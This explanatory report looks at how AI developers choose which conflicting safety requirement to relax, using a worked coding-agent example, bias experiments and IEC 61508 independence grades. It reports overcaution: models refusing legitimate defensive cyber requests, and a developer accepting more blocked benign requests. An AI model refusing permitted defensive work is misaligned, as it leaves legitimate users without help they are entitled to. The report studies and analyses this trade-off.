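# The independence of whoever decides which AI safety requirement is relaxed

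## Conflicting safety requirements and the decision to relax one

A safety requirement for an AI system is a condition that the system, or the company running it, must meet for the system to enter or stay in use. One requirement might limit how often a model helps with cyberattacks, and another might set how long the company keeps its users' conversations. Engineers, lawyers and regulators write these requirements at different times and for different reasons, and sometimes no system can meet them all at once. Someone must then relax at least one requirement by weakening, suspending, reinterpreting or dropping it. The decider is the person or body that chooses which requirement to relax. At AI companies, the decider usually works for the developer, which gains from some choices and loses from others.

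### Specifications and clauses

The most exact safety requirements are written in mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees made from three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. The proof is only as good as the world model. Engineers already write specifications like this for aircraft controllers and robots. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about the world.

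The verifier takes the specification as given. If two clauses in the specification cannot both be satisfied, no system can be certified, and the lack of a certificate does not show which clause should change. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that the specification encodes society's criteria for risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

Most requirements on today's AI systems are set out in a company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by the evaluation organisation METR, includes a sample clause on models that can, half the time, solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing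 it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who gets access to the advanced hacking capabilities. Development and release go ahead only when the risk is "deemed acceptable", a phrase that does not specify who makes that judgement.

### Infeasible sets and minimal correction sets

A set of requirements is infeasible when no system can satisfy all of them. This can happen even when no two of them contradict each other. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024), a paper on checking business processes, gives an example with three rules: step *b* must follow step *a*, step *c* must follow step *b*, and *a* and *c* must never occur in the same process. A process that includes *a* can obey any two of these rules but not all three. Such combinations are hard, if not impossible, for people to spot, so software checks for them.

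In logic, a minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of requirements that cannot all be met together, but removing any one of them makes the rest jointly satisfiable. In *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes*, Kabir and Meel (2025) mention requirements analysis as one use for finding these subsets. They also define a minimal correction set as a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest jointly satisfiable, and from which none can be put back without restoring a conflict.

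Conflicts and repairs determine each other. A proposition in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023) states that the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal "hitting sets" of the minimal conflicts, meaning that each contains at least one requirement from every conflict and nothing superfluous. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) gives an example with four requirements, in which requirement 4 contradicts itself and requirement 1 clashes separately with 2 and with 3. The hitting-set rule gives two minimal repairs for this example, either removing 1 and 4 or removing 2, 3 and 4. A minimal repair removes no requirement needlessly, but it may not remove the fewest requirements or the least important ones.

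### A coding agent with four requirements

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that writes and tests software, and has adopted four requirements for it:

- A: the agent complies with at most 0.1% of harmful cyber requests.
- B: it refuses at most 2% of legitimate defensive cyber requests.
- C: the company keeps transcripts for 90 days, so that it can monitor for misuse.
- D: the company deletes user data after 30 days.

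A and B clash because both depend on the same setting. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, scores how harmful each request looks and blocks everything above a threshold *t*. Raising *t* lets more harmful requests through and blocks fewer legitimate ones, so A holds only for thresholds up to some value *a*, and B only for thresholds from some value *b* upwards. If the classifier separates the two kinds of request well enough, *a* is at least as large as *b*, and any threshold from *b* to *a* satisfies both requirements. Otherwise, *a* is smaller than *b* and no threshold satisfies both.

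The conflict between C and D is simpler. A transcript contains user data, so on day 31 the company must both keep it and have deleted it.

There are two conflicts, AB and CD, and they share no requirements. A repair must relax at least one requirement from each, so there are four minimal correction sets.

| Relaxed | Kept | What the company ends up running |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | B and D | An agent that helps defenders and more attackers, with transcripts gone after 30 days |
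| A and D | B and C | The same permissive agent, with transcripts kept for 90 days |
| B and C | A and D | An agent that stops nearly all attackers and many defenders, with transcripts gone after 30 days |
| B and D | A and C | The same strict agent, with transcripts kept for 90 days |

Relaxing A and B leaves the conflict between C and D unresolved. Relaxing A, B and C works, but the company could then restore either A or B, so the set is not minimal. All four sets in the table pass the logical test, which provides no basis for ranking them.

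Both conflicts have real counterparts. For B, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had sent to language models while defending live computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, about six times the 2% that B allows, and even the most permissive of the three models refused 6.6%. For requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, the refusal rate was 43.8%. The models all date from 2024, so these figures don't show how current models behave, and the study did not measure how often the same models helped attackers. The results show that a 2% ceiling can be hard to meet, but not that A and B must always conflict.

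Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described making this trade, keeping A and relaxing B from the example. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that it deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. For the model Fable 5, it made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch, so that fewer harmful requests would get through, though more benign ones would be blocked. It made the same choice in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company accepted many false alarms in the near term because misuse there could be catastrophic.

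On C and D, Anthropic and OpenAI faced much the same conflict but responded differently. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days' retention for prompts and answers on its most capable models, on the ground that some misuse shows up only across many requests. By default, customers of these models can no longer have zero data retention, under which the company stores nothing. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system to detect misuse across related interactions while leaving customers' zero-retention protections in place. OpenAI said it believed the technique would work, which does not show that it does.

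A redesign that works removes the conflict, so nobody has to relax a requirement. Requirements often conflict only under a particular design. Anthropic later changed its own: Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported in November 2026 that business customers could keep the 30 days of logs on their own cloud services, where Anthropic's software would scan them and its staff could not read them. A better design can also ease the conflict between A and B. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes tiers of access for security professionals, so that the classifier need not treat known defenders like unknown users. Merely claiming to be a defender doesn't seem to help. Campbell and colleagues found that requests stating the user's authorisation were refused more often, 21.8% against 11.6%. But Anthropic warns approved users on the same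 page that some permitted work will still be blocked. Redesign also takes time. Anthropic announced its retention rule in June and released the new system in November, and for the months between someone had to decide which requirement to relax.

### Weights and priorities

One way to choose among correction sets is to give each requirement a weight, the loss from relaxing it, and take the set with the smallest total. In the coding-agent example, the company would relax whichever of A and B weighs less, and whichever of C and D weighs less. Any of the four sets can have the smallest total under some choice of weights, so whoever picks the weights makes the decision. Simple addition may also mislead. If monitoring transcripts catches attackers whom the classifier missed, the loss from relaxing A and C together is greater than the sum of the losses from relaxing each alone. The process-checking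 software in *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* also lets a person decide. By default it selects a correction set by a relevance score, but the user may overrule the score and pick another.

Engineers can also rank requirements instead of weighing them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy did this. Because a car often cannot obey every rule at once, each rule in a rulebook is a measure of how badly an outcome breaks it. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the measure might be the time the car spends above 45. When rules conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails, so a car may cross a double line to avoid a collision. Measuring violations improves on the bare correction set in one respect, because a relaxation is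 usually a matter of degree. The coding agent's owner would raise the limit in A from 0.1% to some higher figure rather than abolish A, and logic does not determine how far to raise it.

Someone still has to choose the ranking. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They split the rule against collisions in two and ranked collisions for which the car is at fault as more serious, so the car stays in its lane. That result is defensible, since swerving would endanger a stranger. But the ranking sorts collisions by fault rather than injury, so under a strict ranking a light collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than a grave one that somebody else caused. They offered the case as an illustration, not as the specification of a real car. They thought national regulation, following public discussion,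 should ideally set the priorities, and developers should settle any remaining ambiguity. No such regulation covers the coding agent's four requirements, so the whole ranking is left to developers.

### Writing, assessing and deciding

Any safety requirement involves three jobs: writing it, assessing whether the system meets it, and deciding whether to relax it when the system cannot. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe a similar division for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer produces the argument, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and decision-makers such as a board or a regulator act on it. They add that the reviewer and the decision-maker are sometimes the same body. METR's template separates the jobs only lightly. Under it, an independent external assessment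 "may inform decisions", which lets the outside assessor advise but not decide.

Trouble of a particular kind follows when one party holds two of these jobs.

The same team might both write a requirement and assess whether it is met. For example, the team that wrote B might also measure the refusal rate and find that it is 5%. The team would have to decide what counts as a refusal. Campbell and colleagues counted flat denials, polite deflections and answers too vague to use. If the team counted only flat denials, the measured rate would drop, perhaps below 2%, without any more defenders getting help. A partial remedy is to make the developer justify the measure as well as the result. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to show that the company followed its framework and to explain why following it keeps risk acceptable.

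Having the same person assess and decide is worse, because a requirement can then be relaxed without any record of it. Suppose tests show the coding agent complying with 0.13% of harmful requests, and one manager both reports the result and approves the launch. She can report the miss and relax A openly, or she can discard a few test prompts as unrealistic, report 0.1%, and launch. The agent is the same in both cases, but in the second nobody else learns that a requirement was relaxed. If someone else assesses the agent, the manager can't change the 0.13% figure and has to defend launching despite it.

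In one real case, the retention rule, Anthropic both wrote the requirement and decided that zero retention would yield to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that the company had argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but not that detection required 30 days specifically. Thirty days may be a sound choice, but an outsider cannot tell how much of it came from the needs of monitoring and how much from what customers would accept. A party that both sets a number and may relax it has little reason to explain either decision.

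### The components of independence

Dividing the jobs among different people does not help if they all answer to people with the same interest in the outcome. Deciders and assessors are independent when they are separated from those who gain by the outcome, and this separation has four components. Line management concerns who gives the person orders, so a safety lead who reports to the executive responsible for the launch date is not independent in this respect. Money covers salary, bonuses, shares and fees, including the fee that a developer pays an outside auditor. Career covers future prospects, whether a promotion, a renewed contract or a job elsewhere in the industry. Appointment is the power to choose and remove the person.

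Someone can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. An outside auditor has no boss at the developer, but the developer may have selected the firm, may pay it, and may decide whether to hire it again. An employee can report directly to the board and still own shares whose value depends on the launch. Calling someone "independent" is therefore incomplete without saying in which respects and how far. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets grades of independence for those who assess safety. But an assessor's independence does not make the decider independent. A company can commission a wholly independent assessment of its coding agent, receive the figure of 0.13%, and leave the choice between A and B to the executive with the most to gain from the launch.

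Full separation also has drawbacks. The developer's staff know what the classifier can do, whether a redesign is near, and which test results to distrust. An outside decider would need access, time and expertise to learn the same things, and the agent's users would have to wait. Outsiders can also be biased. Someone who would be blamed for an attack, but not for turning away defenders, has reason to keep A regardless of its effect on B. Choosing how separate the decider should be from the developer in each of the four components therefore means weighing the benefits of separation against the knowledge lost and the time and money spent.

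## How the developer's interest changes which requirement gives way

The four minimal correction sets for the coding agent have no logical ranking, but they can be ranked by the losses they cause. Each relaxation causes a private loss, which the developer bears, and an outside loss, which falls on everyone else. The figures below are invented, and their unit is arbitrary.

| Requirement relaxed | Private cost | Outside cost | Total |
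|---|---|---|---|
| A: limit on helping attackers | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| B: limit on refusing defenders | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| C: transcripts kept for 90 days | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| D: user data deleted after 30 days | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Relaxing A lets more attacks through, and most of the victims have no dealings with the developer, whereas relaxing B annoys paying customers. Relaxing C shortens monitoring, which does the developer little harm but leaves some misuse undetected. Relaxing D drives away customers who want their data deleted.

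A decider who counts only the developer's losses relaxes A and C. The developer then loses 2, but the total loss is 14, the highest of the four sets. Relaxing B and D gives the lowest total, 11, but 9 of that falls on the developer. Relaxing B and D instead of A and C would therefore spare other people 10 units of harm and increase the developer's loss by 7.

Few deciders ignore other people's losses entirely. Let *w* be the weight the decider gives those losses, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them like the company's own. Relaxing A then counts as a loss of 1 + 8*w*, and relaxing B as 6 + *w*. These are equal at *w* = 5/7, or about 0.71, so the decider relaxes A below that weight and B above it. For C and D, the choice changes at *w* = 2/3, where 1 + 4*w* equals 3 + *w*.

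| Weight on outside cost | Relaxed | Private cost | Outside cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | A and C | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Between 2/3 and 5/7 | A and D | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Above 5/7 | B and D | 9 | 2 | 11 |

A decider with *w* = 1/2 cares a good deal about others but still makes the same choice as a wholly selfish one. In general, the flipping weight is the developer's saving from the more harmful relaxation divided by the extra harm to others. Commercial pressure raises this weight. If a rival releases a more permissive agent and the private cost of relaxing B rises from 6 to 7, the flipping weight for A and B rises from 5/7 to 6/7. A decider with *w* = 0.8 now relaxes A instead of B, even though relaxing B still has the lower total cost.

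### Four routes from interest to decision

The developer's interest affects the decision through smaller judgements, since nobody at a company is likely to write down a value for *w*. Outsiders can see some of these judgements more easily than others.

The developer's interest is hardest to see when it affects how the weights are set. Someone has to estimate that relaxing A costs other people 8, and there is no market price or direct measurement to rely on. A developer who sincerely sets *w* at 1 will still relax A if it puts that cost below 6, an underestimate of just over a quarter. It will relax C if it puts the outside cost of C below 3 instead of 4, the same proportion. If these estimates are written down, they stay in internal documents. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk require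 transparent records of trade-offs between risks and the reasons for them, which would at least let outsiders dispute the estimates.

The company can also read a requirement's scope narrowly. It might decide that A does not cover questions about software flaws that are already public, or that "user data" in D does not include transcripts with the names removed. Either reading could be right, and the second might end the conflict between C and D without harming anyone. But the requirement's wording stays the same, so an outsider who compares this year's text with last year's finds no change, and only people who know how the company reads the clause can object.

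When a developer chooses how to measure a requirement, outsiders can see the resulting number more easily than the method behind it. If an agent just meets A's limit of 0.1%, an attacker who rephrases a request ten times would succeed about 1% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A company can truthfully report either figure, and outsiders have no agreed method to hold it to. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list the lack of standard audit tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI, and note that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders.

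Rewriting the requirement is the easiest to see, if the company publishes it. If one version of A allows 0.1% and the next allows 0.5%, anyone can compare them. The reason for the change is harder to check, because a revision prompted by new evidence can look just like one prompted by a launch date. A company that raises the limit before testing ends also never has to record that it missed the old one. Professionals may also be biased when they judge rules for their own field. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of research on conflict-of-interest policies, financial planners showed motivated bias, and the economist George Loewenstein remarked that medicine and finance had generally made their own rules.

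### Bias without bad faith

An honest person can take any of these routes. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which people had a reason to judge accurately and still tended to favour their own side.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27-page file about a road accident. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. A judge who had read the file had awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this figure. Before bargaining, each student guessed the award and could earn money or grade points for a close guess. In the control group, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants'. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees every five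 minutes.

The researchers asked the remaining pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case. The two sides' guesses then differed by only $4,676 on average, and 4% of pairs failed to settle. In the group's earlier work, warning people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased and seemed to think they were immune themselves. A company could copy the exercise cheaply by having whoever wants to relax A write out the case against doing so, though the researchers did not test it on a safety decision.

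The effect may be smaller than the early studies suggested. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated a 1995 experiment from the same research programme, in which some bargainers learned their role before reading the file and others afterwards. Those who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless called the replication a success. The experiment's design resembles the situation at an AI company more closely than bargaining in general does, because the company's staff know which answer would allow a launch before they read the test results. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, which would occur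 when staff read those results.

Professionals' judgments can also shift toward the interests of whoever hires them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Half of them read that the company in the case had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. The cases were hypothetical and no fee depended on the answers. The auditors had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which probably made them more careful than usual.

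A further experiment in the same paper separated what people said in public from what they believed. The researchers put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had swayed their valuations, the sellers' agents said it had added $0.89 million and the buyers' agents said it had taken off $0.13 million. These reported effects explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

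The buyers' agents' figures were 30% below the experts'. In the coding agent example, an error of just over 25% in estimating outside cost is enough to change which requirements the developer relaxes. The costs in that example are invented, so the comparison shows only that the error need not be implausibly large.

Changing how the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Those on a fixed fee favoured their clients about as much as those with a stake in the price. In a third experiment, no agent gained anything by helping a client, and the bias remained. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a partisan mattered more than money. The evidence is limited, because the payments were only a few dollars and each experiment had 56 agents, and it does not show that a large shareholding would leave an executive unaffected. But it does suggest that taking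 away a decider's shares but keeping the same boss would remove only part of the bias. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals are often unaware how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Disclosure as a remedy

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. The same could happen if a company announced that it profits when requirement A is relaxed and left regulators and customers to discount its judgement.

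Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation of the same title. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds and guessed its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggestion. Advisers who earned more when the estimator was accurate suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimator did not know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a note in large type disclosed it. Disclosure raised the amount by which these advisers' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates from $3.32 to more than $7.

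Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Listeners tend to discount too little. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Their answers shifted towards the figure, and telling them that somebody had chosen it to mislead them made no significant difference. A regulator who begins with the company's estimate of outside cost may similarly stay close to it.

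The finding about advisers has held up better than the claim that disclosure harms the people they advise. FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, records one direct replication of the follow-up study, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). That replication, by Sunita Sah in 2019, again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that the recipients' estimates became higher or less accurate. Moral licensing seems to depend on an audience. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) pooled 115 experiments and, after correcting for publication bias, put the effect at about half a standard deviation when other people were watching and at zero when nobody was. A company discloses its interest in public, where the effect is stronger.

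Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, discuss three experiments in which disclosure helped. It reduced bias when advisers had reputations and recipients received feedback, when recipients could punish bad advice, and when a professional norm put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that advisers in these experiments knew enough about the right answer for biased advice to be a plain lie, and that in the experiment with punishments, recipients who chose to punish a liar always succeeded. Cain was defending his own earlier results. Still, the objection applies well to the coding agent, because nobody knows the outside cost of relaxing A precisely enough to call an estimate of 5 a lie.

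Disclosure can also work by persuading people to avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) quotes Loewenstein's example of doctors who turn down gifts that they would have to declare. An AI developer cannot avoid having an interest in its own product, but it can hand the decision to someone else. Sah's *The paradox of disclosure* (2023) argues more generally for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of revealing them. If the developer keeps the decision, publishing its cost estimates would be more useful than disclosing its interest. A regulator can infer from the interest which way the estimates probably lean, but needs to see the estimates to judge how far.

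### Costs that return to the developer

Harm to others can also hurt the developer, because victims sue, customers leave, and the company itself may be hit. For a developer that cares only about itself, *w* is the share of the harm to others that comes back to it. If liability returns 0.4 of every unit of harm and lost reputation returns 0.2, then *w* is 0.6, and the developer still relaxes A and C. If *w* rises to 0.7, the developer keeps C but still relaxes A.

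Liability law can in principle bring *w* to 1. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case in which a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. This comparison counts both costs equally, whoever bears them. But victims have to trace an attack to the agent and win in court. If they recover their full losses half the time, liability contributes only 0.5 to *w*.

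A cap on liability weakens the effect where the harm is greatest. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry pays for an accident to the available insurance, and Kierans and colleagues point out that this does not limit the damage. Suppose the coding agent's developer had to compensate everyone in full, up to a cap of 4 for each relaxation. C would cost it 5 and D would cost it 4, so it would rightly relax D. But A would cost it 5 and B would cost it 7, so it would wrongly relax A. Kierans and colleagues nevertheless favour caps as a reward for companies that submit to certification. Moore and colleagues also doubt legal penalties because they are distant and uncertain, while the pull of a professional role is immediate. A decider may therefore feel a smaller *w* than the law implies.

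Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and suggest that competition for clients may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. With the coding agent, competition could instead reduce safety, because customers notice a refusal at once, whereas the victim of an attack may never learn which agent the attacker used. Reputation therefore raises *w* for harm that people can trace to the company, and competition raises the private cost of relaxing B.

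An accident can also harm the developer directly. Suppose that relaxing A exposes the company's own systems to attack, at an expected cost of 3. The private cost of relaxing A rises from 1 to 4, and the weight at which the decider switches to relaxing B drops from 5/7 to 2/7. A developer with *w* = 0.6 would then keep A. If the expected damage exceeded 5, even a wholly selfish developer would keep A.

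This may be partly why Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, and why it ended zero data retention for its most capable models. In both cases it accepted a commercial cost and kept the protection against misuse, much like relaxing B and D. Either a high regard for outsiders or a fear of what a serious incident would do to the company would explain these choices, and an outsider who sees only the choices cannot tell which it was.

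### When the decider is an outsider

Outside deciders have interests too. An official who fears blame for an attack has reason to give outside harm more weight than the developer's losses, which makes *w* greater than 1. With the original costs, this does not change the decision, because relaxing B and D is the best choice for any *w* above 5/7.

Giving extra weight to outsiders' costs does damage when relaxing A becomes less dangerous. Suppose potential victims improve their own defences, so that the outside cost of relaxing A falls from 8 to 3. Its total cost is now 4, against 7 for B, so A should give way. But a decider who gives outsiders' costs a weight of *w* compares 1 + 3*w* with 6 + *w*, and relaxes B instead if *w* is above 2.5. An official who ignores the developer's costs always relaxes B. Compared with relaxing A, this saves outsiders 2 but costs the developer 5 more, a net loss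 of 3. The developer may also know the risk better than the official does.

In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents favoured whoever they answered to, even when they gained nothing by it. An official who answers to a frightened public might do the same. None of these experiments tested officials, so how strong their bias would be is a guess.

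## Levels of independence in the IEC 61508 safety standard

Engineers who build safety systems for chemical plants, railways and machinery already use a standard, IEC 61508, that grades how independent assessors must be from the people whose work they check. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. It covers a system's whole life, from the first hazard study to the dismantling of the equipment.

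After studying the hazards, a company gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliably the function has to work. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, compares the level to the weight of snow a roof must carry, which depends on where in Norway the house stands. For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. SIL 4 goes down to one failure in 100,000 demands. The first edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) prohibits claiming fewer failures than that for a single system.

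### The assessor's recommendation

A functional safety assessment uses evidence to judge whether a system achieves the safety it needs. Clause 8 of the standard's first part sets the rules for it. In IEC (1997), a draft from a year before the standard was published, assessors must have access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant information and equipment. They examine every phase of the work and check what the company did about earlier recommendations. They must carry out an assessment before the hazard is present, which for a chemical plant means before start-up. They finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

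Assessors also judge whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from an industry group, contrasts this with validation, which only compares a finished system with its specification. For the coding agent, assessing the requirements would mean reporting both conflicts, A with B and C with D. This assessment matters because, according to the same guidance, specification errors caused almost half of past serious hazardous incidents.

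But the assessor cannot relax the requirements. Under the 61508 Association's checklist, if a design turns out to be unable to reach the SIL the customer specified, the assessor checks whether the project team has told the customer. The customer decides whether to choose a lower target, pay for a better design or cancel the project. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, kept this division when they adapted the standard for American mines. The assessor lists what would turn a rejection into an acceptance, and the equipment's provider has to resolve every item.

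This arrangement works partly because the contractor who misses the target and the customer who set it are usually different companies. The customer will run the plant and employs the people who would be hurt in an accident, so it has its own reasons to refuse a weaker system. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* says plant owners keep the final responsibility for safety even if contractors do all the work. The coding agent has no such customer. Its developer set the 0.1% limit in A, builds the classifier that misses it, and would report the miss to itself.

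In industry, companies also have reason to follow a recommendation because ignoring it can have consequences. Lundteigen notes that authorities can keep a product off the market or stop a plant's operations if the owner cannot show that it is safe. The 61508 Association describes the assessment as evidence of due diligence, which an owner will need if prosecuted after an accident. Without such pressure, the developer could ignore a recommendation to reject.

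Limited time and managers' influence over the plan restrict what even a very independent assessor finds. Assessments are often short. Lundteigen reckons that one or two people prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on site, spot-checking the main documents. The managers under assessment also have to approve the plan, which names the assessors and sets their scope and level of independence. Joint approval helps the assessor get cooperation, but it also lets a manager hold out for a narrower scope. The 61508 Association wants the work to be collaborative, and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive team may need to be less critical and more understanding. That probably helps the assessor get documents, but an assessor who is trying hard to stay on good terms with a team could drift towards its views without noticing, like the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

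### Persons, departments and organisations

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three grades of independence in clauses 3.8.10 to 3.8.12. Sammarco and Fries draw their definitions largely from the standard, but they call the third grade a "third party".

- An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
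- An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisation in its management and other resources.

An engineer from the billing team at the coding agent's developer could assess the classifier as an independent person, even if she and the classifier's designers report to the same executive. The company's internal audit department could serve as an independent department. An outside testing firm would normally be an independent organisation.

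All three definitions depend on who did the work. Of the four components of independence, they clearly cover only line management, and only from the second grade upwards. "Other resources" presumably includes budgets and staff, but an assessor could satisfy every definition while holding the developer's shares or hoping for a job there. Yokogawa, which both makes and assesses safety systems, offers independent assessments whatever brand the client has installed. If it assessed a Yokogawa system, the grade of independence would depend on how separate the assessing unit was from the project team, not on the company's interest in its product's reputation.

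### The two tables

Clause 8 sets the minimum grade in two tables. One bases the grade on how badly people could be hurt if the safety system failed when needed. It applies to the early phases, when the company analyses hazards and sets requirements, and to the late ones, from installation through operation and modification to dismantling. The other bases the grade on SIL and applies to the phase in between, when engineers design and build the electronics and software. The division makes sense at least for the early phases, because a company that is still studying its hazards has no SIL yet.

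The two tables have the same pattern of marks, so one grid can show both. The standard labels the four consequences A to D, but this report already uses those letters for the coding agent's requirements, so the grid describes the consequences instead.

| Who assesses | Minor injury; or SIL 1 | Serious permanent injury or one death; or SIL 2 | Several deaths; or SIL 3 | Very many deaths; or SIL 4 |
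|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | X | X1 | Y | Y |
| Independent department | – | X2 | X1 | Y |
| Independent organisation | – | – | X2 | X |

X marks the minimum grade, Y marks a grade that is insufficient, and a dash means no recommendation for or against. The grid is based on the 1997 text but uses the 2010 edition's marks, with X replacing HR ("highly recommended") and Y replacing NR ("not recommended"). Yokogawa's written description of the 2010 grades for each SIL matches the grid.

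Only one of X1 and X2 applies to a given system. For a safety function at SIL 2, X1 requires at least an independent person, and X2 requires at least an independent department. At SIL 3, X1 requires at least an independent department, and X2 requires an independent organisation. If a system has several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the minimum level of independence.

According to IEC's 1997 text, X2, the stricter grade, becomes more appropriate than X1 when the company has no experience with a similar design, the design is more complex or more novel, the technology is new, or the design's features are not standardised. Sammarco and Fries add a lack of service history to these factors. There is no score or threshold for choosing between the grades. Unless a standard for the industry settles the matter, the company picks a grade and should write down why.

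The 1997 text let a company go below the recommended minimum, or even use a grade the grid marked as insufficient, as long as it recorded its reasons. According to Yokogawa's summary, the 2010 edition is stricter, at least for SIL 4, which only an independent organisation can assess.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many companies discover late in a project that their assessor is not independent enough, when the assessors may already be part of the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a reason to emphasize this problem. An AI company that started looking for an assessor in the week before a launch would have the same problem and less time to fix it.

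### Internal units that count as organisations

A note to clause 8 loosens the strictest grade, "independent organisation", by letting a company use its own staff if they belong to an internal unit that is skilled in risk assessment and separate from the main developers in management and other resources. The note also says that a small company may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. The IEC repeated the point in its published answers to common questions, which Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces.

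Even where failure could kill very many people, the assessor and the developer may belong to the same company. The company pays the assessment unit's staff, who may own its shares and may want their next promotion in another part of it. The unit's head ultimately reports to the same chief executive as the developers. The advantage for the company is that the assessor knows the technology and has easy access to the people who built it.

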